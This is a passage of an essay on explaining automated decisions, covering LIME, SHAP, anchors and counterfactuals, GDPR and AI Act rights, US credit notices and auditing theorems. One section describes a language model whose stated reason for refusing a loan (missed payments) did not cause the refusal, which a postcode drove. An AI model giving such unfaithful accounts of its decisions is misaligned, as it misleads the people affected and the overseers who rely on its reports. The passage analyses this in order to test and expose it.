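Leonelli's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that these methods show which features influenced an output but not whether the reasoning meets any explicit standard. Leonelli would build the standard into the system beforehand. In a benefits office, for instance, experts and legal authorities would draw up a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables (employment status, income, residency, contribution record) and the probabilities that link them. A language model would read the claimant's documents and propose a value for each variable.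 The network would check that the values are consistent, send questions back to the language model if they are not, and compute the result. A claimant could then challenge a particular variable or link, or the officials' decision to include it.

This would let people inspect the grounds for a decision, which is a real gain, but those grounds may still be bad. If the officials added a variable for postcode, for example, it would still stand in for ethnicity. The design also relies on a language model to read the documents and to put the result into words. If the model misreads a part-time job as a full-time one, it may produce values that are consistent but wrong. Leonelli offers an architecture and a worked scenario, not a trial, and regards the step from ordinary language to the network's variables as the least certain part of the design.

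Studies of explanation methods often don't measure whether explanations help people contest decisions. The students who tried out anchors predicted a model's outputs, and the practitioners who compared explanations of summaries judged which looked more faithful. Someone who contests a decision has to tell a faulty one from a sound one. To test that, researchers would need decisions with known faults, some due to wrong data and others to bad grounds, and would count how many of the faults people catch with and without an explanation. They would also have to count the sound decisions that people wrongly dispute. An explanation that makes every decision seem reasonable would lower both counts, so it would look like a success if researchers counted only the wrongly disputed decisions.

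### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

European law treats explanation as a means of contesting a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is necessary for a contract or rests on the person's consent, Article 22(3) entitles her to ask for human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on what that information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

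A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judges call CK. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had scored her automatically and found her credit standing too low. When she asked how it had scored her, the firm gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was not enough. The firm told her nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, accepted that the firm had complied. CK went back to court, and the Vienna court that heard her complaint believed that the firm's information contradicted the facts, because it suggested that she was creditworthy.

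That court appointed an expert, who listed what the firm should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see scores that the firm had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation she had received. The item about ranges matters because the first lender's refused applicant would learn from it that 12 months in a job is enough, whereas LIME's quartiles suggested 20.

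The Court of Justice set a different test. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly and briefly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must also be able to understand how the company used the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For a credit profile like CK's, a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the data had been different.

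That last option closely resembles the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues. The first lender could write to its refused applicant: "We used your payment record, your job tenure and your savings. Without the missed payments, or with a longer tenure, we would have approved you. Savings alone would not have been enough." This would probably pass, since every sentence is true of the lender's system and the letter names all the data. If the letter cited only the missed payments, she would not know that the lender had also used her tenure and savings. A list from LIME has the same fault if it includes only six of the twenty features a system uses.

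Surrogate weights also describe only an approximation of the lender's formula. At the default kernel width, LIME's surrogate puts the applicant's risk at 0.82, or 0.43 without the missed payments, while the lender's formula gives 0.9 and 0.3. The judges asked for the principles actually applied, so a lender that has its own formula has little excuse for describing the surrogate instead.

The postcode letter also passes. "We used your postcode, and with a southern one we would have approved you" is brief, clear and true. The right to an explanation doesn't depend on whether the ground for the decision is acceptable; other rules cover that. Article 22(4) restricts automated decisions based on special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin. But a postcode is not itself a record of ethnic origin, and the provision doesn't mention data that stand in for it.

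Dun & Bradstreet had claimed that a trade secret excused it from telling CK more. The judges ruled that a company making such a claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in general whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did. This review partly makes up for the missing list of other people's scores, which the expert had wanted. CK may not be able to check the firm's account herself, but an authority with the protected information can compare it with the system.

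### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply when a loan officer reads a score and then decides. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, is broader in this respect. It lets a person ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation must have relied on the system's output, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR.

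Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, which include scoring people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. It is less clear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026 and that none of the listed exceptions postpones Article 86. But the amendments delay the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that those sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can claim an explanation of its use until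 then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

When the right does apply, a local explanation will cover only part of it. Two loan officers might each receive a score of 0.9 for the same applicant. One refuses everyone who scores above 0.5 without opening the file. The other calls the applicant's employer, considers the answer and then refuses the loan. LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual would explain the score identically in both cases, although the system's role in the two decisions was very different. The applicant needs to know which officer handled her application, because only the second could have noticed a mistake in her record.

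Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations could satisfy Article 86 at all. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down, in a precise sense, what the system could be like, and common methods fail this test for complex systems. This standard is demanding for a right that concerns one decision. A refused applicant who learns that a longer job tenure would have got her the loan can act on it, even if it reveals little about the rest of the system. As a remedy, Günther and colleagues suggest that developers state whether an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. This would help the applicant too, because she will be older when she reapplies and her income may have changed, so she needs to know whether a longer tenure will still be enough.

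BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, asks for much more. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment also governs the meaning of Article 86, because both concern a right to an explanation and courts should read each in light of the rights it serves. People can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, so an explanation should enable them to recognise a breach worth complaining about, such as a lack of effective human oversight or the use of biased data. BEUC also wants organisations to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly whenever they decline a request.

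No local explanation contains that kind of information. The weights for a single refusal don't show whether anyone validated the system or whether its training data were skewed. BEUC is a consumer advocate and its paper is not law, but its argument follows the same steps as the judges' reasoning in CK's case. If courts accept that argument, a lender will have to explain how it runs its system as well as why the system gave a certain score.

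### American notices of refusal

American law requires lenders to give reasons for a decision rather than explain the logic of a system. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must state its specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that this holds even when the lender relies on a complex algorithm. Mondaq's *CFPB says creditors must provide reasons for taking adverse action* explains that a lender can't simply cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

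On 12 May 2025, the Bureau withdrew the circular that set out this position (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). But the circular only interpreted the duty. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy group, noted at the time that the Bureau's withdrawal of 69 guidance documents had not changed the underlying statutes and regulations. Lenders must therefore still give specific reasons, although the Bureau's guidance no longer states that complexity is no excuse.

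Some local explanations suit this duty better than others. The anchor for the first lender's refused applicant is "missed payments and short job tenure", which would make a good notice. A list of weights would add her lack of savings, which raised her risk from 0.7 to 0.9 but did not change the decision. If the lender included it, she might spend a year saving for nothing. When there are more features, methods can also rank them differently, so the choice of method affects which reasons the applicant sees.

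A notice that cited the woman's northern postcode would be specific and accurate, but whether the lender may use postcodes depends on the same Act's ban on discrimination. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had included an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a neutral rule could be unlawful because it affected one group much more than another, even if nobody intended that. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the Bureau's final rule of April 2026 expressly eliminates the test. The rule's effective date is 21 July 2026 (CFPB, 2026).

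The Bureau argues that the Act's wording concerns a lender's intent, not the effects of its actions. NCLC's *CFPB guts core Equal Credit Opportunity Act protections* objects that this new reading contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul* notes that lenders remain liable if they choose a neutral criterion as a proxy with discriminatory intent. KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026) reports that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on unequal effects are unchanged, so effects may still count under those laws, which matters especially for mortgages.

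This change reduces what an explanation can do for the woman. Under the effects test, learning that her postcode decided the outcome would lead her to the refusal rates of 67% and 5%, which would be strong evidence. Under the new rule she has to show why the lender chose postcodes, and no explanation of the system can help with that. Two lenders could adopt the same formula, one to keep minority customers away and the other because it fitted past data. Their systems would give the same answer to every query, so every local explanation of one would also be correct for the other. She would have to look for evidence of intent in the lender's emails and meeting minutes.

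### When the explainer would rather not explain

In all these legal settings, the organisation that made the decision also writes the explanation, and it may not want the recipient to challenge the decision successfully. This conflict of interest can keep an explanation from serving its purpose even if no one lies. Günther and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bordt and colleagues that explanations produced after the fact do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

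Suppose that the second lender changes its formula. The score now starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.3 for missed payments and by 0.3 for a northern postcode. The woman has both, so her score is 0.7 and the lender refuses her. Changing either factor would bring the score down to 0.4. Two counterfactuals are therefore true and equally near:

- "Without the missed payments, we would have approved you."
- "With a southern postcode, we would have approved you."

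If the lender sends her only the sentence about missed payments, she learns nothing about the postcode. An auditor who tested the letter against the system would find it correct. The lender could choose between two true explanations, and it had a motive to choose the one that was easier to defend. Organisations can also manipulate explanations, and auditing them afterwards is difficult.

One answer is to take away the lender's choice of which change to report. The GDPR test does this in part, since the woman must be able to understand which of her data the lender used, including the postcode, though she might overlook it in a list of twenty items. A regulator could go further and require lenders to report every change to a single feature that would have reversed the decision. For a system with twenty or thirty features this needs few queries, at least if each feature has only a handful of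 possible values, and it would put both sentences in her letter. But the list would be empty if no single change were enough. For example, if a third factor had raised her score to 1.0, she would have had to change two things at once.

Another answer is to let someone else, such as an adviser or a consumer organisation, submit altered applications. They would soon try a southern postcode. Even lenders with nothing to hide have reasons to resist this. Competitors could copy a system that they can query freely, and applicants could learn to change whatever raises their score without becoming more likely to repay. A supervisory authority could run the queries with less risk of either, and the Court of Justice has already given authorities a role where trade secrets are involved.

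The conflict is not always so sharp. A developer who uses LIME to find faults in her own classifier has no reason to mislead herself. Even a lender may be willing to tell a refused applicant about missed payments, because it gains if she clears her debts and comes back as a good customer. It has most reason to withhold grounds it could not defend in public, which are the ones a person contesting a decision most needs to know. The worry is therefore serious for credit, hiring and benefits, but it is an objection to letting one side choose the explanation, not to explaining single decisions.

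CK's case shows how hard it can be to get an honest account of a decision. An Austrian court had ruled in her favour by 2019, but in 2025 judges were still deciding what the firm had to tell her. The dispute went to the EU's highest court over a contract worth €10 a month. One case can't show how often firms resist like this.

### A language model's own reasons

Language models can write explanations of their own decisions. As Leonelli observes, organisations are building them into systems that make or inform decisions in public administration, healthcare and law, where a decision tree cannot simply replace them. A lender might have a language model read an application, decide on it and state its reason in plain English. Such a reason is easy to read and does not require a surrogate, a kernel or a list of components.

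It is also just another output of the model. A model trained to produce plausible text can write a plausible reason for a refusal whether or not that reason had any influence, so the lender has to check it in the same way as any other explanation. Suppose that the model refuses the northern woman and cites her missed payments. A language model may answer differently each time, so the lender runs it 100 times on each of three versions of her file, with these invented results:

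| Version of the file | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 90 |
| Missed payments removed | 86 |
| Southern postcode | 15 |

Removing the missed payments changed the number of refusals by only four, which could easily be chance, while changing the postcode changed it by 75. The stated reason therefore did not produce the refusal, although a reader who saw only the model's letter would have no cause to doubt it. A lender that sent her this letter in Europe would not have described the principles it actually applied.

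Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text can affect the decision, just as the model's next sentence depended on the intermediate line "She now has 8 apples". The lender can test this by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes. But even reasoning that affects the decision may leave out other factors that also affect it. The model might write two paragraphs about missed payments and rely on both, while the applicant's postcode makes both the reasoning and the decision harsher without being mentioned.

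Stated reasons also tend to mix explanation with justification. A model is likely to write that missed payments predict default and that a refusal is therefore prudent. A reader can judge whether this argument is good, and if it is, she may assume that it also caused the decision, but the argument's quality is no evidence of that. The model may have given a good reason for a refusal that had a different cause, as the lender did when it cited missed payments although its system had used only the postcode.

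Stated reasons can still be useful. A method that alters the file can only reveal the influence of things that somebody thought to alter, and an application made up of letters and bank statements contains a great many things that could be altered. If the model writes that two documents give different start dates for a job, the lender can correct one of the dates and run the model again, a test the lender might never have thought of alone.

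## What explanations of single decisions show about the whole model

A regulator has to know how a lender treats everyone, and could try to learn this by combining explanations of single decisions. How well this works depends on what each explanation reveals about other cases.

The first invented lender's formula was

risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × (missed payments × short job tenure) + 0.2 × (no savings)

The lender approves an applicant with missed payments, a long job tenure and no savings, because her risk is 0.3. Changing one answer at a time gives her weights of 0 for missed payments, 0.6 for a short tenure and 0.2 for a lack of savings. The refused applicant's weights, in the same order, are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Both sets are exactly right, but a regulator who saw only the approved applicant's weights might conclude that the lender ignores missed payments. Her explanation doesn't rule this out, because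 a lender that used 0.1 + 0.6 × (short job tenure) + 0.2 × (no savings) would give her the same risk and the same weights. That lender would refuse everyone with a short tenure, including people who have never missed a payment.

Averaging the weights doesn't help much, because it hides differences between applicants. Missed payments have an average weight of 0.3 over all eight kinds of applicant, but their weight is 0.6 for four kinds and 0 for the other four.

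From an explanation of this narrow kind, a reader can work out the lender's output for four of the eight kinds of applicant: the applicant's own kind and the three that differ from it in one answer. The refused applicant's linear formula also happens to be right about two of the others, but her explanation doesn't guarantee it. With 20 yes-or-no factors, a reader could work out the output for 21 of 1,048,576 profiles, or 0.002%.

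For the small lender, one more explanation can cover the remaining profiles. An applicant with no risk factors differs from the refused applicant in every answer, so their two explanations share no profiles and together cover all eight. With 20 factors, covering every profile would take at least 49,933 explanations.

An outsider who knows something about the form of the formula needs far fewer queries. If each of the 20 factors has a fixed effect that doesn't depend on the others, one explanation is enough to work out the risk for every profile. If the factors can also interact in pairs, 211 well-chosen queries are enough. Much of the disagreement about what local explanations reveal is about whether such assumptions are justified.

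### Choosing which decisions to explain

Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to help people decide whether to trust a whole model as well as a single prediction. Nobody will read thousands of explanations, so they added a method called SP-LIME, which selects a few. It first explains every case in a data set and records the size of each weight in a table *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The importance of feature *j* is

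Iⱼ = √( Σ over cases i of |Wᵢⱼ| )

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that have a nonzero weight in the explanation of at least one of them. If the reader has time for ten explanations, SP-LIME looks for the ten cases with the greatest coverage. Finding the best ten is NP-hard, so SP-LIME adds one case at a time, always choosing the one that raises coverage most. The coverage a given case would add never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, guarantees that the method reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

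SP-LIME avoids showing the reader the same words repeatedly. But coverage counts features, not the different ways a model uses them. The refused applicant has a nonzero weight for all three of the lender's factors, so her explanation alone has full coverage, and SP-LIME's next choice of applicant is arbitrary. A reader might never learn that missed payments don't affect decisions about applicants with long tenures.

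SP-LIME needs a further step to build its table for photographs, because a patch in one picture doesn't correspond to a patch in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing features such as colour, but leave the problem open.

### Combining explanations

A regulator could also explain every decision and combine the results. This is practical for ensembles of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that computes exact Shapley values for these models. The method takes polynomial time, according to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), so a program can apply it to a whole data set.

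A common summary averages the absolute Shapley values for each feature. With marginal averaging, the lender's averages are 0.15 for missed payments, 0.15 for tenure and 0.1 for savings. These averages also hide the interaction, which is visible in the individual values. Among people with missed payments, that feature's Shapley value is 0.225 for those with a short tenure and 0.075 for those with a long one. A chart with one dot per person would show two clusters, and the regulator could look for what distinguishes them. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) likewise recommends combining many local explanations in a way that stays faithful to each case.

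SpRAy, a method for images, automates the search for clusters. It groups similar heatmaps, which show how much each part of an image contributed, to find suspicious patterns in the model's behaviour (*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Grouping the lender's applicants by their single-change weights would give four groups of two, and comparing the groups would show when missed payments matter.

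*Survey of explainable machine learning* argues that sums of this kind may themselves be opaque. In its example, a predicted mortality rate of 4 is the sum of 2.5, 0.5, 3 and −2. Someone who sees only those numbers doesn't know what they mean or why it makes sense to add them. This objection is too strong for readers who know how Shapley values are defined, but most patients and loan applicants don't.

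Rules are easier to combine because each keeps its conditions when it joins the others, whereas an average discards them. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes GLocalX, which builds a global explanation by merging similar local ones in stages. If every kind of applicant had an exact rule, merging the duplicates could leave three: refuse people with missed payments and a short tenure, approve people with no missed payments, and approve people with a long tenure. These rules reproduce all the lender's decisions, though not its risk figures. When anchors conflict, the program needs a way to choose which one to follow.

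*GLEAMS* (2024) builds the global model first. It divides the inputs into rectangular cells, and continues until a linear model fits the black box well in each cell. A person's explanation is the linear model for her cell, and the cells together describe the whole system. For the lender, two cells are enough:

- Without missed payments, risk = 0.1 + 0.2 × (no savings)
- With missed payments, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 × (short job tenure) + 0.2 × (no savings)

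A black box with many interactions needs many more cells, eventually too many for anyone to read. The result is also still a surrogate. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020), which trains a global model to agree with counterfactual explanations, warns that such a model may not fully reproduce the black box's reasoning.

A global ranking of features is also less reliable when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose a lender records income and rent, which rise together. One training run might produce a system that relies on income, and another an equally accurate system that relies on rent. A faithful ranking would put income first for one system and rent first for the other. A ranking that stays the same across runs is wrong about at least one system, unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility*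 (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. A regulator therefore can't assume that last year's ranking still holds after the lender retrains its system.

### Newsgroups, huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can judge a whole model from a few explanations. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. After Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test messages but rose from 57.3% to 69.0% on web pages about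 the same two subjects.

The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, which of two versions of the model would work better in the real world. Each person saw explanations of six messages, each up to six words long. People were good at choosing the better version, although the test scores alone would have led them to the worse one. They did better with LIME than with a method that removes one influential word at a time, and much better when SP-LIME chose the messages than when the messages were chosen at random.

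Explanations also helped people repair the classifier. Ten people each read ten explanations of the original version and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues trained ten new classifiers without those words, showed each to five more people, and repeated the process, ending with 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, although the participants had never seen those pages and were not experts in machine learning. Each person spent about 3.6 minutes per round.

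In the best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a wolf without snow and one for a husky in snow. They then showed the students the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

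| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. Sokol and Flach's doubts about hiding snow with its own average colour apply here too. But the students reached the right conclusion. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

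Both faults were common, and people could recognise them. A fault that affects one case in a thousand would seldom appear in ten explanations, and not every reader would recognise a northern postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity.

### When an explanation leaves everything open

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation reveals about an otherwise unknown system. They start from a class of possible systems, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. Once the output for one case is known, only the systems that give that output remain possible. They call this set F_predict. Once the explanation is known too, only the systems in F_predict that would have the same explanation remain, and these form F_explain. For the approved applicant, F_explain includes both the lender's real formula and the one that ignores missed payments.

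An explanation might rule out a few systems and leave a set that is just as varied. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels:

Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each random draw, the formula takes the score of the function whose outputs best match the labels, then averages these scores over the draws. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a set with one function has a complexity of 0. An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) is less than Rₙ(F_predict).

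Suppose that an outsider knows only that the lender approves or refuses each of eight equally common kinds of applicant. With one random applicant (n = 1), some function in the set can match the label unless the outsider already knows that applicant's outcome, so the complexity equals the share of outcomes still unknown. Seeing one decision leaves seven unknown, for a complexity of 7/8. The narrow explanation leaves four unknown and lowers it to 1/2. With 20 yes-or-no factors, the explanation lowers the complexity only from about 0.999999 to 0.99998, so it is informative by the definition but reveals almost nothing. When features can take any value on a continuous scale, a few known outputs are a negligible share of the total, and the complexity may not fall at all.

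The definition also excludes explanations that are true but useless. A lender could tell an applicant, "We refused you because our system's output was a refusal." This explanation depends on the system, concerns the right case and never changes between runs, so it would pass many tests of faithfulness. But it fits every system that refuses the applicant, so F_explain and F_predict are the same set.

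Gradient explanations fail in a less obvious way. Take all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The proof that a gradient is uninformative about them goes roughly as follows:

1. Draw random inputs and labels, and take a function *g* in F_predict that fits the labels as well as possible.
2. None of the inputs will be exactly the case x₀, so a small enough ball around x₀ contains none of them.
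3. Inside the ball, bend *g* until its gradient at x₀ matches the explanation. Leave it unchanged everywhere else.
4. The new function belongs to F_explain and fits the labels as well as *g* did.

The two sets therefore have the same complexity. The argument works because a differentiable function can turn as sharply as one likes.

Shapley values have the same limitation when the features are continuous, even though they depend on outputs far from the case. They then depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the case. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any sample of other inputs with leaves too small to contain such points. Günther and colleagues don't give a separate proof for LIME, but its weights are also averages over many outputs, and a flexible enough function could probably fit a random sample while keeping those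 averages the same.

An explanation becomes informative if someone can guarantee that the system is simple, or if the explanation itself covers a whole region:

| Explanation | Uninformative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes |
| Shapley values | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
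| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| Some change that reverses the decision | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The nearest change that does so | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

If an anchor has no exceptions, the model makes the same decision for every case that meets the anchor's conditions. The nearest change that alters a decision also settles the decision for a whole region, because every case closer than that gets the original decision. In practice, though, programs that search for counterfactuals usually return a nearby change without proving that it is the nearest. For functions with bounded slopes, a gradient can be informative if the developer also guarantees that the gradient changes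 only gradually within a stated distance of the case.

These results show whether an explanation reveals anything, but not how much it reveals. For example, if a function's slope and the rate at which that slope changes are both limited, the gradient is informative no matter how high the limits are. If the limits are very high, though, the gradient may have no practical use.

### Attributions no better than guessing

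In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether an attribution shows how the output would change if a feature rose or fell slightly from its value in the case being explained. Their theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline, and which treat each term of an additive model separately. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

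Take two invented lenders whose approval scores depend on savings:

| Savings | Lender A's score | Lender B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| £8,000 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| £10,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £12,000 | 0.68 | 0.4 |

Two lenders, A and B, score an applicant who has £10,000 in savings. Measured from a baseline of no savings, her savings get an attribution of 0.4 from both lenders. But saving another £2,000 would raise her score with lender A and lower it with lender B, so she can't tell from the attribution alone whether saving more would help.

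Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any pair of local behaviours, provided the class of models is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions. Whatever rule a person uses to turn the attribution into an answer, her guaranteed rates of correct answers satisfy

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the rate of correct answers for systems that behave in one way, and specificity is the rate for systems that behave in the other. Each is measured on the system of its type with the lowest rate. For a coin toss, sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1.

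The researchers also ran experiments, since a worst case may be rare. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 cases from each data set, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect, or whether the effect was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tables. On images, every method was about as accurate as guessing, but the features were single pixels, so this result is little evidence about how LIME performs with patches.

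Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the question directly by querying the model. Suppose that the output can't change by more than *L* times the change in a feature. They prove that *n* random queries within a distance δ can detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and no false alarms. If *L* is 1, five queries detect a 1% effect within a 5% change about 92% of the time. Ten features that change together take roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate of over 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the features. Even this method depends on an assumption about the system, since without a limit on how fast the output changes, an effect could hide between any two queries.

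### Auditing from the outside

Someone who doesn't trust the lender has to check its explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) describes an auditor who can't choose inputs and sees only decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. A consumer organisation that pooled its members' letters would be in this position. Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple model that should match the system's decisions in that region. To check it, the auditor needs the sample to include other people from the same region.

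The required sample grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population in the smallest region, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the locality. They prove that an auditor needs about this much data and that this much is enough. If the lender used 20 independent yes-or-no factors, each true of half the applicants, a narrow explanation would cover 21 of 1,048,576 profiles. The auditor would have to see about 50,000 applicants, on average, to find one in that region.

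Making the regions larger doesn't always help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres, where a classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a person on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball is either wrong about at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

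Anchors for tables are easier to check because they aim for high coverage. The refused applicant's anchor covers a quarter of the eight profiles, so a sample of 1,000 people would contain about 250 to check it against. The analysis excludes Shapley values because they have no region in which to test them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access, perhaps to the model itself or its training data. Even permission to submit chosen inputs would help a great deal. With 20 factors, an auditor could check one narrow explanation completely with 21 queries instead of waiting for similar people to apply. But an explanation that passes this check can still mislead, as the second invented lender's letter did by leaving out the postcode.

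### What a sample of explanations can establish

The students found the snow despite these theorems partly because they assumed, reasonably and correctly, that a classifier that had used snow in several photographs would use it in others. The theorems don't make that assumption and allow the system to be almost anything.

Random sampling can also provide evidence without any assumption about the system's form. If a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 random cases right, that is good evidence that it would be right about 94% of the time on similar cases, however complicated it is. Yet 1,000 known outputs don't reduce the Rademacher complexity of the class of all differentiable functions, because a function can bend to match each of them and do anything elsewhere. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, an ordinary test set is therefore uninformative too. Their standard measures what the evidence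 rules out, but a random sample can make something very unlikely without ruling it out.

Günther and colleagues add that a set of uninformative explanations is still uninformative, however large it is. That holds for gradients, in their sense of "uninformative", but a random sample of explanations can still show how often a fault occurs. If a fault affects a share *p* of cases and the explanation always reveals it, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random explanations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup messages, so six explanations would have a 77% chance of including it, and ten would have a 92% chance. For a fault in one case in a thousand, ten explanations would have a 1% chance, and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%.

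Six explanations with no sign of a fault are only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it. At the usual 95% level of confidence, they show only that the fault affects fewer than 39% of cases, and even that holds only if the six cases were chosen at random. SP-LIME chooses varied cases instead, which gives a reader a better chance of seeing different faults but doesn't show how common each fault is.

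The calculation also requires each explanation to be right about its own case, which SHAP can't guarantee for questions about small changes. A regulator who can query the system could measure the postcode's effect without using explanations. She could take 1,000 random applications, change only the postcode in each, and count how many decisions change. The count would show how much the postcode matters across the population, but to learn whether it affected the decision for an applicant outside the sample, she would have to test his file too.

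### Thinking one understands

People who read explanations of single decisions may overestimate how well they understand the whole system, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, gave people without technical training a spreadsheet-like display of Shapley values for predictions about loan defaults. Forty took part with a moderator and 107 online without one. The participants used the explanations of single cases to form a picture of the whole model, but they became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined it.

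For example, someone who has seen the weights for the lender's approved applicant may feel sure that a short tenure leads to refusal. She would then predict a refusal for an applicant with a short tenure and no missed payments, but the lender would approve that applicant.

People's preferences and their ratings of their own understanding are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) compared explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. Most participants preferred global explanations to local ones, but that doesn't show that they could predict the model's output better. The husky study is more convincing in this respect, because three evaluators read the students' answers and judged whether they had identified the snow.

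### Looking inside the system

An auditor who could read the lender's formula would see that missed payments count only in combination with a short tenure. A neural network is harder to read, even when every number in it is available. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that common tools for examining a network can mislead. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Other tools break the activity down into simpler features, which may not correspond to anything that causes the output.

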